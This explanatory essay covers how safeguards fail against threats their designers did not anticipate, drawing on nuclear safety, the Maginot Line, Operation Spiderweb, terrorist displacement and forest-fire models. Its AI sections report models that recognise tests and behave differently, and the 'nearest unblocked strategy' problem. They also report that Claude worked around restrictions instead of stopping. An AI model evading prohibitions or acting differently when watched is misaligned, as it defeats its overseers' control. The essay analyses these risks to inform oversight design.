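# How safety and oversight systems perform against threats their designers did not anticipate

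## What a threat model is and how a threat can fall outside it

A safeguard is any single measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include seawalls, smoke alarms, and filters that stop a chatbot from answering certain requests. Designers have to build each safeguard against particular kinds of harm. An engineer designing a seawall, for instance, chooses its height based on a belief about how big the waves get. A design's threat model is the full set of such beliefs about who or what could cause harm, by what route, and with what means.

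Some of these assumptions are written in a document that a regulator has signed. Others are never written down, usually because the designers did not notice they were making them. A threat is unanticipated if it falls outside the design's threat model, even if someone elsewhere foresaw it. Engineers have long had to deal with such threats, and the people who oversee AI systems now face them too.

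The term has a narrower meaning in computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack on a system and its defence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also uses the term mostly for cases where somebody intends harm. The wider sense, which includes storms and worn valves, suits the question of why defences fail, since designers can be wrong about a storm in much the same way as about an attacker.

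### What a nuclear plant has to withstand

Nuclear power is a good example because the industry writes down so much of its threat model. Engineers call the written part the design basis, which is the set of events, with their sizes, that a plant must withstand. Under the definition in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary, the plant must withstand them without exceeding authorised limits, such as those on releases of radioactive material. An earthquake can be part of a design basis only if its strength is stated.

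The accidents on the list are hypothetical but specific. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design-basis accident* entry, a plant must survive each of them without losing the systems that protect public health. *Accidents and Transients*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives examples: the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel bursts, or the largest pump pushing water through the core suddenly stops. Engineers then calculate whether temperatures and pressures would stay within set limits.

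*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by the IAEA's safety advisory group, describes how early designers chose which accidents to plan for. They considered single initiating events and selected among them by rough frequency, which they estimated from general industrial experience. Each accident they chose stood for a family of similar ones, on the reasoning that a plant able to withstand the heaviest load in the family could withstand the rest. This method is sensible, but it misses some accidents. A list of single events leaves out two unrelated faults on the same day, and an event that happens once in a thousand years will probably not show up in industrial experience.

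Designers do not stake everything on the list being right. They also use defence in depth, which means several safeguards arranged so that harm requires all of them to fail. In a water-cooled reactor, four physical barriers typically stand between the radioactive material and the public: the fuel material itself, the metal cladding around it, the boundary of the cooling circuit, and the containment. Five levels of protection surround those barriers:

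1. Cautious design and good construction keep the plant running normally.
2. Control systems catch deviations early.
3. Dedicated safety systems handle accidents within the design basis.
4. Staff manage severe accidents that go beyond it.
5. Emergency services protect people off the site.

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses five levels of defence. The early version of defence in depth had only three and covered only accidents within the design basis, meaning those the plant was designed to withstand. Research into severe accidents and the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island led the industry to plan for accidents beyond the design basis, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident drew attention to off-site emergency planning.

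The IAEA advisory group acknowledges that nobody can guarantee threats will stay within the design basis. The rules for protecting against threats beyond it are looser. Engineers use deliberately pessimistic assumptions and add margins for threats within the design basis, but rely more on best estimates, their most realistic guesses, for threats outside it. So a threat slightly too big for the design basis may meet noticeably weaker protection than one that just fits.

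### Four ways of falling outside

A threat can lie outside the model in at least four ways.

- **It is larger than assumed.** The tsunami of March 2011 came over the seawall at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan.
- **It takes another route.** At Three Mile Island no great pipe burst; a valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.
- **It is of another kind.** A saboteur tampers with a plant's control software, while the safety analysis covers only broken equipment and bad weather.
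- **The world has changed since the design.** Roads and roofs have spread across the valley upstream, and rain now reaches the river faster than it did when engineers set the height of the flood bank.

One disaster can belong under two of these headings, but the distinction is useful because the repairs differ. Extra margin helps against a threat that is too large, as when a higher wall stops a higher wave, but it does not stop a saboteur. When the world has changed, the original analysis may have been correct when it was done, so an auditor who rechecks the old calculations will find nothing wrong with them. Somebody has to compare the assumptions with present conditions. The nuclear industry does this through what the IAEA calls a periodic safety review, a reassessment at regular intervals that covers ageing, modifications, operating experience, technical developments and the condition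 of the site.

### Threats that nobody imagined, and threats that somebody did

Most threats outside a design basis can be imagined in advance. NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* entry applies the term to accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. The advisory group's 1996 report gives a severe flood as an example of an extremely unlikely event that the original designs of working plants had not explicitly addressed.

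The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb uses "black swan" to mean a rare event with an enormous impact. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, the risk researcher Aven (2015) uses the term for any extreme event that surprises people given what they knew and believed, and identifies three types. In the first, nobody knew that such an event could happen. In the second, other people knew, but the people assessing the risk did not. In the third, the assessors knew about the event but judged it so improbable that they did not believe it would occur.

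Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, object that this definition is too broad and would keep the phrase for events that nobody knew about. They use cases to argue that the wider definition misleads the people who manage risk. For example, a company that discounted a known danger benefits from sharing a label with a company that had no way of knowing. The defence of the wider definition is that it prompts people to act. Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven was a main contributor, treats most surprises as failures to see what people ought to have seen, and calls for staff to look for them.

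The label for a surprise probably matters less than a record of its type, because each type calls for a different response. If someone else already knew about the threat, the remedy is to consult more people. If the designers excluded the threat, someone should recheck their reasons. If nobody imagined it, no list of threats would have included it, so the system has to rely on general robustness and a way to limit the damage.

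Designers often exclude a threat because its estimated probability is low. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association gives the example of an analyst estimating the probability of a large leak on an offshore installation next year. The historical record suggests 2 such leaks per 100 installation-years. This installation has never had a large leak, but it has had quite a few small ones, and the analyst settles on 5 in 100. This should be written as P(*A*|*K*), the probability of the leak *A* given the background knowledge *K*. *K* includes data and also assumptions, for instance that workers follow a certain procedure. In practice people often shorten the expression to P(*A*), leaving out *K*. A manager who reads "5 per cent" then cannot see that the figure depends on the procedure and no longer describes the installation if the crew stops following it. Any judgement that a threat is too unlikely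 to design for depends on *K* in the same way.

After a disaster, it becomes much harder to tell whether a threat was unimagined or neglected. *Swans rhinos and elephants are animating risk debates*, from GARP, an association of risk professionals, points out that largely unheeded risk assessments and warnings came before the 2008 financial crisis, and that much the same is true of the damage from Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy. Such warnings look decisive to a reader who knows the outcome, but at the time they competed with warnings about things that never happened, and nobody could yet tell which were right. Hindsight can therefore make an unimagined threat look foreseen, because an investigator who searches enough files will usually find a memo that seems to have predicted it.

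The error runs in the other direction too. People who dismissed a danger have every reason to call it unimaginable afterwards.

The best check is the record from before the event. It can show whether anyone described this event at roughly this size and by this route, whether the description reached the people who set the design, and how many equally confident warnings from the same years came to nothing. Counting the failed warnings is tedious and easy to skip, but a single prescient memo is weak evidence without that count.

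### Hazards that do not react, and adversaries who do

If engineers raise a flood wall by a metre, floods keep arriving at the same rate and fewer of them get over. A burglar, unlike a flood, adapts to the defence, so one who finds a new lock on the front door tries the window.

For this reason, nuclear regulators list design-basis accidents separately from what the IAEA calls the design basis threat, a description of the insiders and outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage. The plant's guards, fences and locks have to work against people who fit that description. "Threat" here means a person or group with the motivation, intention and capability to do harm.

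Past records are better evidence about chance hazards than about adversaries. A century of river levels is decent evidence about next year's river, but a century without a break-in is weaker evidence about future break-ins, because the would-be thieves were responding to the defences of the day and may respond differently to new ones. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association makes the related point that an analyst can assign a probability of 0.5 to both a coin toss and a terrorist attack, with very strong knowledge behind the first figure and perhaps almost none behind the second. Engineers can test against a chance hazard under representative conditions plus a margin, but when they test against an adversary they have to look for the worst conditions, since the adversary will be looking for them too.

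### The layers of AI oversight

AI oversight consists of the tests, monitoring, access limits, human review and rules that people use to keep AI systems' behaviour in check. The threats it must guard against depend on who the adversary is, if there is one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the sources of harm on that basis.

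In misuse, the adversary is the user, who might want help with a cyberattack. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly (in a broad sense) causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI system running a power grid might overload a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault. The groups overlap, and the paper does not present them as complete.

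Misalignment has no real counterpart in a reactor, because a reactor has no aims. The nearest equivalent in a nuclear plant is a disloyal employee. Shah and colleagues make the same comparison when they propose treating the AI system as an untrusted insider, an idea they borrow from computer security.

The safeguards come in layers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, survey them along with their weaknesses.

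| Layer | What people do | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests | Human approval, which steers much of the training, is a flawed proxy for good behaviour |
| Tests before release | Evaluators measure dangerous abilities; "red teams" play the attacker and look for failures | Test conditions differ from real use, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them |
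| Monitoring in use | Filters screen requests and answers; other monitors check the model's visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts | Visible reasoning can be an unreliable guide |
| Access limits | Developers vet users, release models in stages and confine AI agents to closed environments | Confinement also limits the useful work an agent can do |
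| Human review | People approve or override the system's decisions | People trust automated output too readily and cannot match its speed |
| Outside rules | Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to disclose information about risks | In early 2026 the requirements were too new for anyone to judge their effect in detail |

Safety measures cover some kinds of threat better than others. User vetting and request filters aim mainly at misuse, while training and the monitoring of reasoning also address misalignment. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, to be the main protection. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) agrees that such practices should cut accidents significantly when developers implement them properly, but says the industry often follows the "move fast and break things" habits of consumer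 software. Threats from interactions between systems are covered least. A single developer can do little about them, and Bengio and colleagues note that defence in depth may play less of a role for harms that arise across society as a whole.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the layers with stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice sits in front of solid cheese in the next. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects that this picture treats failures as random, when risk depends on how a system is put together, and favours removing hazards over stacking defences in front of them. The objection is strongest where there is an adversary, who deliberately looks for holes that line up. It applies less to defence in depth as nuclear engineers practise it, because their doctrine requires designers to work to make the levels independent.

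AI developers have also begun to write down something like a design basis. Shah and colleagues plan for systems that match or exceed the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly. If AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem, which would then fall outside the design basis.

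The safety frameworks that AI companies publish also have a limited scope. Most of those that Bengio and colleagues reviewed concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on advanced autonomous behaviour. Unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery get less attention, although both are known threats.

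## Adversaries who take a route the defence does not cover

An adversary can study a defence and attack where it gives the least cover. The standard example is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France built along its eastern border in the 1930s. When Germany invaded in May 1940, its main force went round the northern end of the forts, and France fell in under six weeks. The line has been a byword for wasted defence ever since, and a book review in The Critic, a British magazine, lists it with the guns at Singapore as a stock example of military failure between the wars. Historians who have studied the line closely judge it less harshly.

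### What the Maginot Line was for

The Maginot Line's forts covered the border from a point opposite Luxembourg to the Rhine. Laws of 1930 and 1934 paid for 19 large artillery forts and 32 smaller infantry forts, according to the historian Kevin Passmore's *What Was The Maginot Line?* (2025). The largest, Hackenberg, had a crew of about a thousand and stood on the most direct route from Germany to Paris.

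The Maginot Line did much of what its builders wanted. It shielded the French army's mobilisation in September 1939, as Karine Varley notes in History Today's *‘The Maginot Line’ by Kevin Passmore review*, and it blocked the easiest routes to Paris, Alsace and Nice. History Hit's *3 Graphics That Explain the Maginot Line* describes Ariel Roth's argument that the line's main purpose was to discourage a direct assault, so that any German attack would have to come through the Low Countries and the French would gain time. If Roth is right, French planners were trying to cause displacement, in which an adversary moves to another target or method after a defender blocks one.

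Displacement helps a defender who is ready on the route the attacker takes instead. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, expected the main attack in central Belgium and the Netherlands. The high command did not consider the area around Sedan, further south, to be vulnerable, because the Ardennes forest and the River Meuse protected it. Fortifications there only had to delay an enemy until reinforcements arrived. The French had therefore considered the Ardennes route, but they largely assumed that an army that might come that way would move too slowly to do much harm before help came.

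On 10 May Gamelin sent the best Allied forces north into Belgium and the Netherlands. Three days later German infantry crossed the Meuse at Sedan, Monthermé and Dinant, and tank divisions then drove for the Channel. Their advance cut off the troops in the north, who were the ones best able to reinforce Sedan. The Germans had originally planned to sweep through Belgium to the coast, but changed their plan and concentrated on the weakest points. Varley adds that the original plan would not have been so immediately disastrous for France.

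The forts of the Maginot Line held up well. According to EBSCO's *Maginot Line Is Built*, the Germans studied them afterwards and were impressed by how little damage their bombing had done. Plaques at the fort of Schoenenbourg record that its garrison went into captivity undefeated. Passmore instead blames the defeat on the advance into Belgium. He points out that this advance owed much to a rejection of defensive thinking, which counts against explaining the defeat by a "Maginot mentality".

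The Maginot Line was still partly to blame for the defeat. Nearly half of France's two million front-line soldiers were serving on it at any given time, and Passmore thinks the army's heavy commitment to it hampered the Belgian operation. It was not impregnable either, since six German divisions attacked one stretch on 14 June and forced the French back, although by then France had all but lost the campaign. Varley attributes the final defeat to weakness in the air, poor communications and the failure to locate German forces. On balance, the plan failed more than the forts did, but a better guess about the Ardennes might not have saved France.

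### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at four Russian air bases with small drones. Distance was supposed to protect some of these bases. Olenya, in the Arctic, is about 1,900 km from Ukraine, and Belaya, in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km away. A drone or missile launched from Ukraine would have had to fly that far and get past air defences on the way.

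Ukraine launched the drones in Operation Spiderweb from just outside the Russian air bases it was attacking. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks. Russian drivers, apparently unaware of their cargo, parked near the airfields, at fuel stations and in lay-bys. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control and 117 drones took off, too close to their targets for the layered air defences to react in time.

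Accounts of the damage differ widely. Ukraine claimed to have struck 41 aircraft, and CSIS states as fact that it struck more than 40. Five days after the attack, the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, put the confirmed minimum at 13: eight Tu-95 bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport plane. A year later the think tank CEPA cited estimates of at least 12 aircraft destroyed and three damaged, but its own account describes four damaged at Olenya alone. Confirmed losses are roughly a third of Ukraine's claim, though the true number may be higher.

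Even the low count is a serious loss, because Russia had about 50 Tu-95s before the attack, by Weaver's estimate, and no longer makes them. CSIS estimates that each drone cost $600 to $1,000, so the 117 that flew cost at most about $117,000, not counting the trucks, the smuggling and more than 18 months of planning.

This route is also hard to close. Russian ports alone handle the equivalent of more than six million standard containers a year, and Weaver points out that a quick look inside would not have revealed the hidden compartment. Soon after the attack, there were reports of huge traffic jams as police inspected trucks. Weaver thinks the attack could be repeated. CEPA doubts that Ukraine could easily repeat it at the same scale, because Russia is now better prepared and the first attempt took so much work, but expects smaller versions to be feasible. Both could be right, since a defender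 who learns about a route can make it harder to use even if they can't close it.

### Dividing a defence between three routes

French commanders defended the Ardennes lightly because they thought an attack there would be slow. Russian commanders seem to have prepared almost no defence against an attack from trucks near the runway. A small calculation shows how these two mistakes differ.

*The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes the models economists usually use for such problems, in which the government chooses its defences first and the attackers respond. Suppose a defender knows of three routes and estimates the chances that the next attack will use them at 80, 15 and 5 per cent. The defender has nine units of defence, such as guards, money or hours of inspection, to divide among the routes. An attack succeeds with probability 1/(1+*x*), where *x* is the number of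 units on its route. It always succeeds if there are no units and succeeds half the time if there is one, and each further unit helps less than the one before.

If the forecast is right, the defender should minimise the attacker's average chance of success, which is the sum of *p*/(1+*x*) over the routes, where *p* is the chance of an attack on each. At the best division, a little extra defence would lower this average equally on every route, since otherwise moving some defence from one route to another would lower it further. That happens when 1+*x* is proportional to the square root of *p*. The table compares this division with an equal split.

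| Route | Assumed chance of attack | Units, following the forecast | Attack succeeds | Units, equal split | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 6.1 | 14% | 3 | 25% |
| Second | 15% | 2.1 | 32% | 3 | 25% |
| Third | 5% | 0.8 | 56% | 3 | 25% |
| Not on the list | none assumed | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

If the forecast is right, attacks succeed 19 per cent of the time on average when the defender follows it, against 25 per cent under the equal split. The forecast-based division is clearly better against a hazard that does not react, such as a flood. But it leaves the third route weak because attacks there seemed unlikely. An attacker who can see the defences will choose that route because it is weak, and will succeed 56 per cent of the time. The equal split lets more attacks succeed on average if the forecast is right, but it limits the success rate on every listed route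 to at most 25 per cent.

Neither way of dividing the budget protects a route missing from the list. Doubling the budget to 18 units and splitting it equally would cut the success rate on each listed route to 14 per cent, but attacks on the missing route would still succeed 100 per cent of the time. Finding the missing route would help far more, because spreading the original nine units equally over all four routes would cut the success rate on each to 31 per cent.

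A defender can also keep some units in reserve. Suppose two units guard each listed route and the remaining three can move to wherever the attack comes. An attack on a listed route then meets five units and succeeds 17 per cent of the time, while an attack on the missing route meets three and succeeds 25 per cent of the time. This is better than the equal split on every route, provided the reserve arrives in time. France counted on reinforcements reaching Sedan, but they arrived too late.

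### How often attackers switch

The 56 per cent figure is based on an attacker who can use any route equally well. Real attackers have habits, skills and limited money, so some may give up when a defender blocks their usual method. The best-known test of whether attackers switch methods concerns metal detectors at airports.

American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports in other countries soon followed. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its statistical method analyses several kinds of attack together and estimates how the count of each changed after a new policy began, so it could detect whether a measure against hijacking also affected the number of kidnappings. Enders explains the underlying theory in the University of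 Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*: terrorist groups economise on scarce resources much as firms do, so if one kind of attack requires more resources than before, they will switch to similar kinds.

The results fitted the theory. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) reports that after the detectors arrived, hijackings fell by 14 per quarter, from an earlier worldwide average of just over 16, while hostage incidents that did not involve planes rose by almost 12 and assassinations by 7. The three categories together rose by about five incidents a quarter, even though a count of hijackings alone would have suggested a great success. Some other attacks, including incidents involving diplomats, fell along with the hijackings.

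Something similar happened after the United States fortified its diplomatic missions in October 1976. Attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight per quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military staff rose as attackers waited for them to leave the secured compounds. Sandler argues that such shifts can leave society worse off, because the new attacks may do more harm than the ones they replace.

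*The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), a later review that pooled this work, searched more than 20,000 reports on terrorism and found only seven studies rigorous enough to include. Airport screening was associated with 6.3 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, and the net effect could not be distinguished from zero. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because 13 of the review's 16 estimates for airport screening come from papers by Enders and Sandler, sometimes with a co-author. The reviewers also warn that combining such different measures is for illustration only. CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports*, a US Justice Department summary, adds that most of the data end in 1988 and may not describe airports today.

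*Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) challenged the displacement claim more directly. It used detailed records of 828 attempted hijackings before 1986 and separated those by terrorists from the rest, many of which were by people who wanted to get to Cuba or extort money. Metal detectors and extra police at checkpoints reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. If terrorists carried on hijacking at the same rate, a rise in their other attacks can hardly be displacement from hijacking.

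This does not settle the matter. Terrorist hijackings were rare in the data, and only five started in the United States, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The two teams also used different records. Several measures against hijacking began within weeks of each other in early 1973, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the detectors.

Later studies have mostly found less displacement than Enders and Sandler did. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors came in, and found that some of their other attacks increased and some decreased. Criminologists call such a decrease a diffusion of benefits, meaning that a measure also reduces crime it was not aimed at. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested whether tighter security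 inside the United States after 11 September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad, and found that attacks fell in both places.

Research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Crime moved elsewhere or changed form (displacement) in 26 per cent of their observations, and fell beyond the measures' intended targets (diffusion of benefits) in 27 per cent. When displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the amount of crime prevented. Israel's West Bank Barrier may have had a similar effect on terrorism. Perry found that suicide bombings and other attacks fell with little apparent displacement, although attackers in some places turned to more opportunistic attacks.

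Displacement therefore happens, but by no means always. Hsu and colleagues suggest one reason for the differences. Most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with conflicts at home, and few can strike far away, so losing the chance to attack inside the United States changed little about what they did. Displacement should be greatest when attackers are committed to a goal and have another way to reach it that is about as easy. For example, a group that wants hostages can take them in a building instead of on a plane, but someone who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba has few other ways to get there.

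### Prohibitions on an AI system

An AI system pursuing a goal can get round a prohibition without being hostile to the people who imposed it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the website Arbital. Suppose a system chooses whichever action scores highest on some measure, and its programmers dislike that action. If they add a penalty for it, the new top-scoring action is likely to be a similar one that falls just outside the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored well on the original measure. The penalty leaves that measure in place, and similar behaviour scores well on it too.

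Yudkowsky gives the example of a system whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it identifies giving people heroin as an option, and the programmers penalise that. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it starts looking into a new drug that is not on the schedule. After several more patches, the system goes back to chores and the problem seems fixed. Then it becomes more capable again and finds options that nobody had thought to exclude. A patch can therefore pass every test at the time and fail later, because a more capable system can find options that it could not find during testing.

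Yudkowsky gives three conditions for the problem to arise:

- The system searches for actions by their results, so that blocking one action leaves it looking for others with the same result.
- The setting is too complicated for people to list every similar action. In noughts and crosses they could, because there are only nine squares.
- The designers cannot state exactly what they want. In chess they can, because the rules define a win, and a program that plays to win needs no endless series of patches.

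In terms of the three-route example, each penalty defends a listed route, and the system's search then finds routes that are not on the list. A list of forbidden actions serves as a threat model and, like any other, has gaps. Yudkowsky therefore prefers a list of permitted actions, with everything else forbidden by default. This also prevents the system from taking useful actions that nobody approved in advance.

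In the comments under the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objects that sensible developers would never build a system to maximise something and then rule out the bad solutions one at a time, because that approach looks doomed. On this view, the problem is a good reason to avoid that design but doesn't help much in predicting what will go wrong in practice. Yudkowsky replies that Christiano's preferred design, a system that acts as its overseers would approve, would probably end up searching for the highest score as well.

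Christiano was right that developers would not simply write down a goal such as happiness and add penalties to it. They train today's models largely on human judgements of their answers, but they also give the models tasks to finish and restrictions to obey. In most of the unintended actions that Anthropic reported in October 2026, its model Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Evidently, a model can do this without having been given a hand-written goal with penalties.

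### Whether blocking a route is still worthwhile

Arbital's *AI safety mindset* takes Yudkowsky's pessimism about barriers further. It calls the habit of strengthening a barrier that an attacker can walk around "Maginot Syndrome", and compares it to raising a gate in the middle of a desert from a hundred metres to two hundred.

A defence can make attacks harder even when it leaves other routes open. Dugan and colleagues estimate that the chance of success for hijackings of flights from the United States fell from 30 to 5 per cent after the measures of early 1973. Even if some hijackers switched to other crimes, they had lost a method that used to work. Ukraine needed more than a year of preparation and a smuggling operation to get its drones near the Russian bases. Many would-be attackers do not have that much time or skill, and long preparation gives the defender more chances to notice them.

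According to the Arbital article, this holds for human adversaries. Good computer security can force a government that wants to read someone's files to send a burglar to the house, which is slower and riskier than getting them over the internet. The article says the same probably would not hold against an AI system that outclasses people as much as people outclass mice. It concludes that the first line of defence should be an AI that does not want to do harm, with barriers as a precaution in case that fails.

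How much a barrier helps depends on how hard it is for the particular adversary to get around it. A terrorist group may need months to learn a new kind of attack and may lose some of its members in the process. A software agent may be able to try another approach within seconds and with almost no effort, so blocking a single action may hardly slow it down. Developers can make switching approaches harder by changing what happens after a blocked attempt. An agent that simply gets an error message can keep searching, but if it has to stop until a person has reviewed what it was trying to do, each attempt delays it and its overseers learn something about its aim.

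## Defences tuned to the expected hazard and weaker against others

A weak spot in a defence can lead to disaster even if nobody is looking for it. In the three-route example, following the forecast protected the likeliest route at the expense of the third. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, written around 2000 by the physicist Carlson and the engineer Doyle, examines the same trade-off in a simple model of forest fires, where there is no attacker. The title is their term for the condition of a system that copes very well with the disturbances its designers planned for and badly with others.

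### A forest laid out for expected fires

The model forest is a square grid, with 32 sites on each side in Carlson and Doyle's examples. Each site either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark lands on one site. If the site is empty, nothing happens, but if it holds a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the sites where the spark might land.

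In a forest planted at random, adding trees raises the yield only up to a point. Beyond that, the trees join into one huge cluster that a single spark can destroy. A planned forest can be much denser because a few lines of empty sites act as firebreaks, dividing the trees into separate patches.

The best places for firebreaks depend on the spark map, the assumed chance of a spark at each site, which serves as the forest's threat model. Carlson and Doyle used a map in which sparks are far more likely near one corner. They filled the grid one tree at a time, always choosing the site that gave the highest expected yield, and reached yields above 0.9. Where sparks were likely, the firebreaks ended up close together with small patches of trees between them. Elsewhere the trees stood in large unbroken patches, because a firebreak there would take up growing space and rarely stop a fire.

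### How large the patches become

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out a formula for the best patch size. They treated the forest as a continuous area of total size 1 instead of a grid. The best size for the patch around any point is

s = (ag/p)^(d/(d+1))

where:

- *s* is the area of the patch, as a share of the whole forest
- *p* is the chance of a spark per unit of area at that point
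- *a* is the cost of a unit length of firebreak, in lost yield
- *g* is a number close to 1 that depends on the shape of the patches
- *d* is the number of dimensions, which is 2 for an ordinary forest.

The formula balances expected fire damage against the cost of firebreaks. In two dimensions, each unit of land adds *ps* to the expected damage, because a spark lands on it with chance *p* and burns an area *s*. It also needs firebreaks costing 2*ag*/√*s*, since smaller patches need more firebreak per unit of land. The total is lowest when a small increase in *s* adds as much in fire damage as it saves in firebreaks. This happens when *p* = *ag*/*s*^(3/2), which gives *s* = (*ag*/*p*)^(2/3).

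Suppose sparks are 1,000 times rarer in the northern half of a forest than in the southern half. The best patches in the north are then 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times as large as those in the south. These sizes are sensible if the assumed spark rates are right. A northern fire burns 100 times as much land, but fires there are 1,000 times rarer, so a tree in the north is a tenth as likely to burn as one in the south.

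### When the sparks fall evenly

A northern patch is 100 times as large as a southern one. Under the assumed map, almost every fire starts in the south, and the average fire burns the area of 1.1 southern patches. If the map is wrong and sparks are equally likely everywhere, half the fires start in the north and the average fire burns the area of 50.5 southern patches, about 46 times as much, even though every firebreak is still in place and working.

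The table compares this layout with one that uses the same total length of firebreak to make patches of equal size throughout the forest.

| Layout | Average fire if the map is right | Average fire if sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Patches sized for the assumed map | 1.1 units | 50.5 units |
| Equal patches | 3.3 units | 3.3 units |

The tuned layout suffers a third as much damage as equal patches if the map is right, but 15 times as much if sparks fall evenly. Equal patches therefore have the lower expected damage if the planter thinks there is even a 5 per cent chance that sparks fall evenly.

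Carlson and Doyle describe the same reversal in their model. If planters design a forest for sparks with a bell-shaped spatial distribution and the sparks then fall evenly, larger fires become more common than smaller ones, because a large patch is a bigger target. A randomly planted forest avoids this weakness because its expected fire sizes don't depend on where sparks tend to land, but it yields much less.

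The tuned forest is also sensitive to mistakes in construction. A single tree in a firebreak can let fire spread to the next patch. Carlson and Doyle note that designers can guard against such flaws by planting fewer trees than the maximum-yield layout calls for, much as engineers leave a safety margin.

### Accepting a lower yield to avoid ruin

Newman and colleagues point out that maximising the yield is risky even if the spark map is right. In a two-dimensional forest tuned to a bell-shaped map, fires at least 100 times a given size are only 1,000 times rarer than fires of at least that size, so enormous fires still happen occasionally. A planter who cares only about the average yield accepts this, because losing the whole forest once lowers the average as much as losing a hundredth of it a hundred times.

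Their alternative is a planter who is averse to large losses. If a fire burns a share *s* of the forest, this planter scores the outcome as (1−*s*)^*α*/*α* and picks the layout with the best average score. When *α* is 1, the score falls in proportion to the loss, and the planter picks the original layout. Lower values of *α* penalise large losses more heavily. When *α* is −1, the score is −2 if half the forest burns, −10 if 90 per cent burns and −100 if 99 per cent burns. Losing the whole forest would score minus infinity, so the best layout rules that out.

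The planter avoided total losses by giving up less than 2 per cent of the average harvest. On a grid with 128 sites on each side, the mean yield was 0.904 for the original layout, 0.900 with *α* at −3 and 0.888 with *α* at −5. Newman and colleagues add that the planter could have to give up more in other versions of the model, for instance where firebreaks are expensive.

They also conjecture, but did not test, that the risk-averse forest would cope better if the spark map changed, because its largest patches are smaller and a spark in an unexpected place would have less to burn. This is convincing for sparks that fall evenly, since fires in the largest patches then cause most of the damage. But the original layout would do better if sparks became even more concentrated in the dangerous area, because with the same total amount of firebreak, making patches smaller in the quiet areas makes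 them slightly larger in the dangerous one.

### Competition and divided ownership

*Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) lets layouts evolve instead of having a single planter choose them, as in the models so far. It simulates up to 1,000 small forests that reproduce with occasional random changes and compete for space. The simulation scores one type, the "tortoises", on its average yield over every possible spark, and the other, the "hares", only on the spark that happens to land in that generation.

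Sparks rarely landed in the far corner, so hares that lost their firebreaks there had room for more trees and usually scored higher. These hares soon took nearly all the space, and the tortoises survived only because the simulation reserved 50 places for each type. Eventually a spark did land in the far corner and killed almost all the hares. The tortoises spread into the empty space, the hares gradually overtook them, and the cycle repeated. Protection against rare hazards can therefore disappear without anyone deciding to remove it, because those without it do better in most years.

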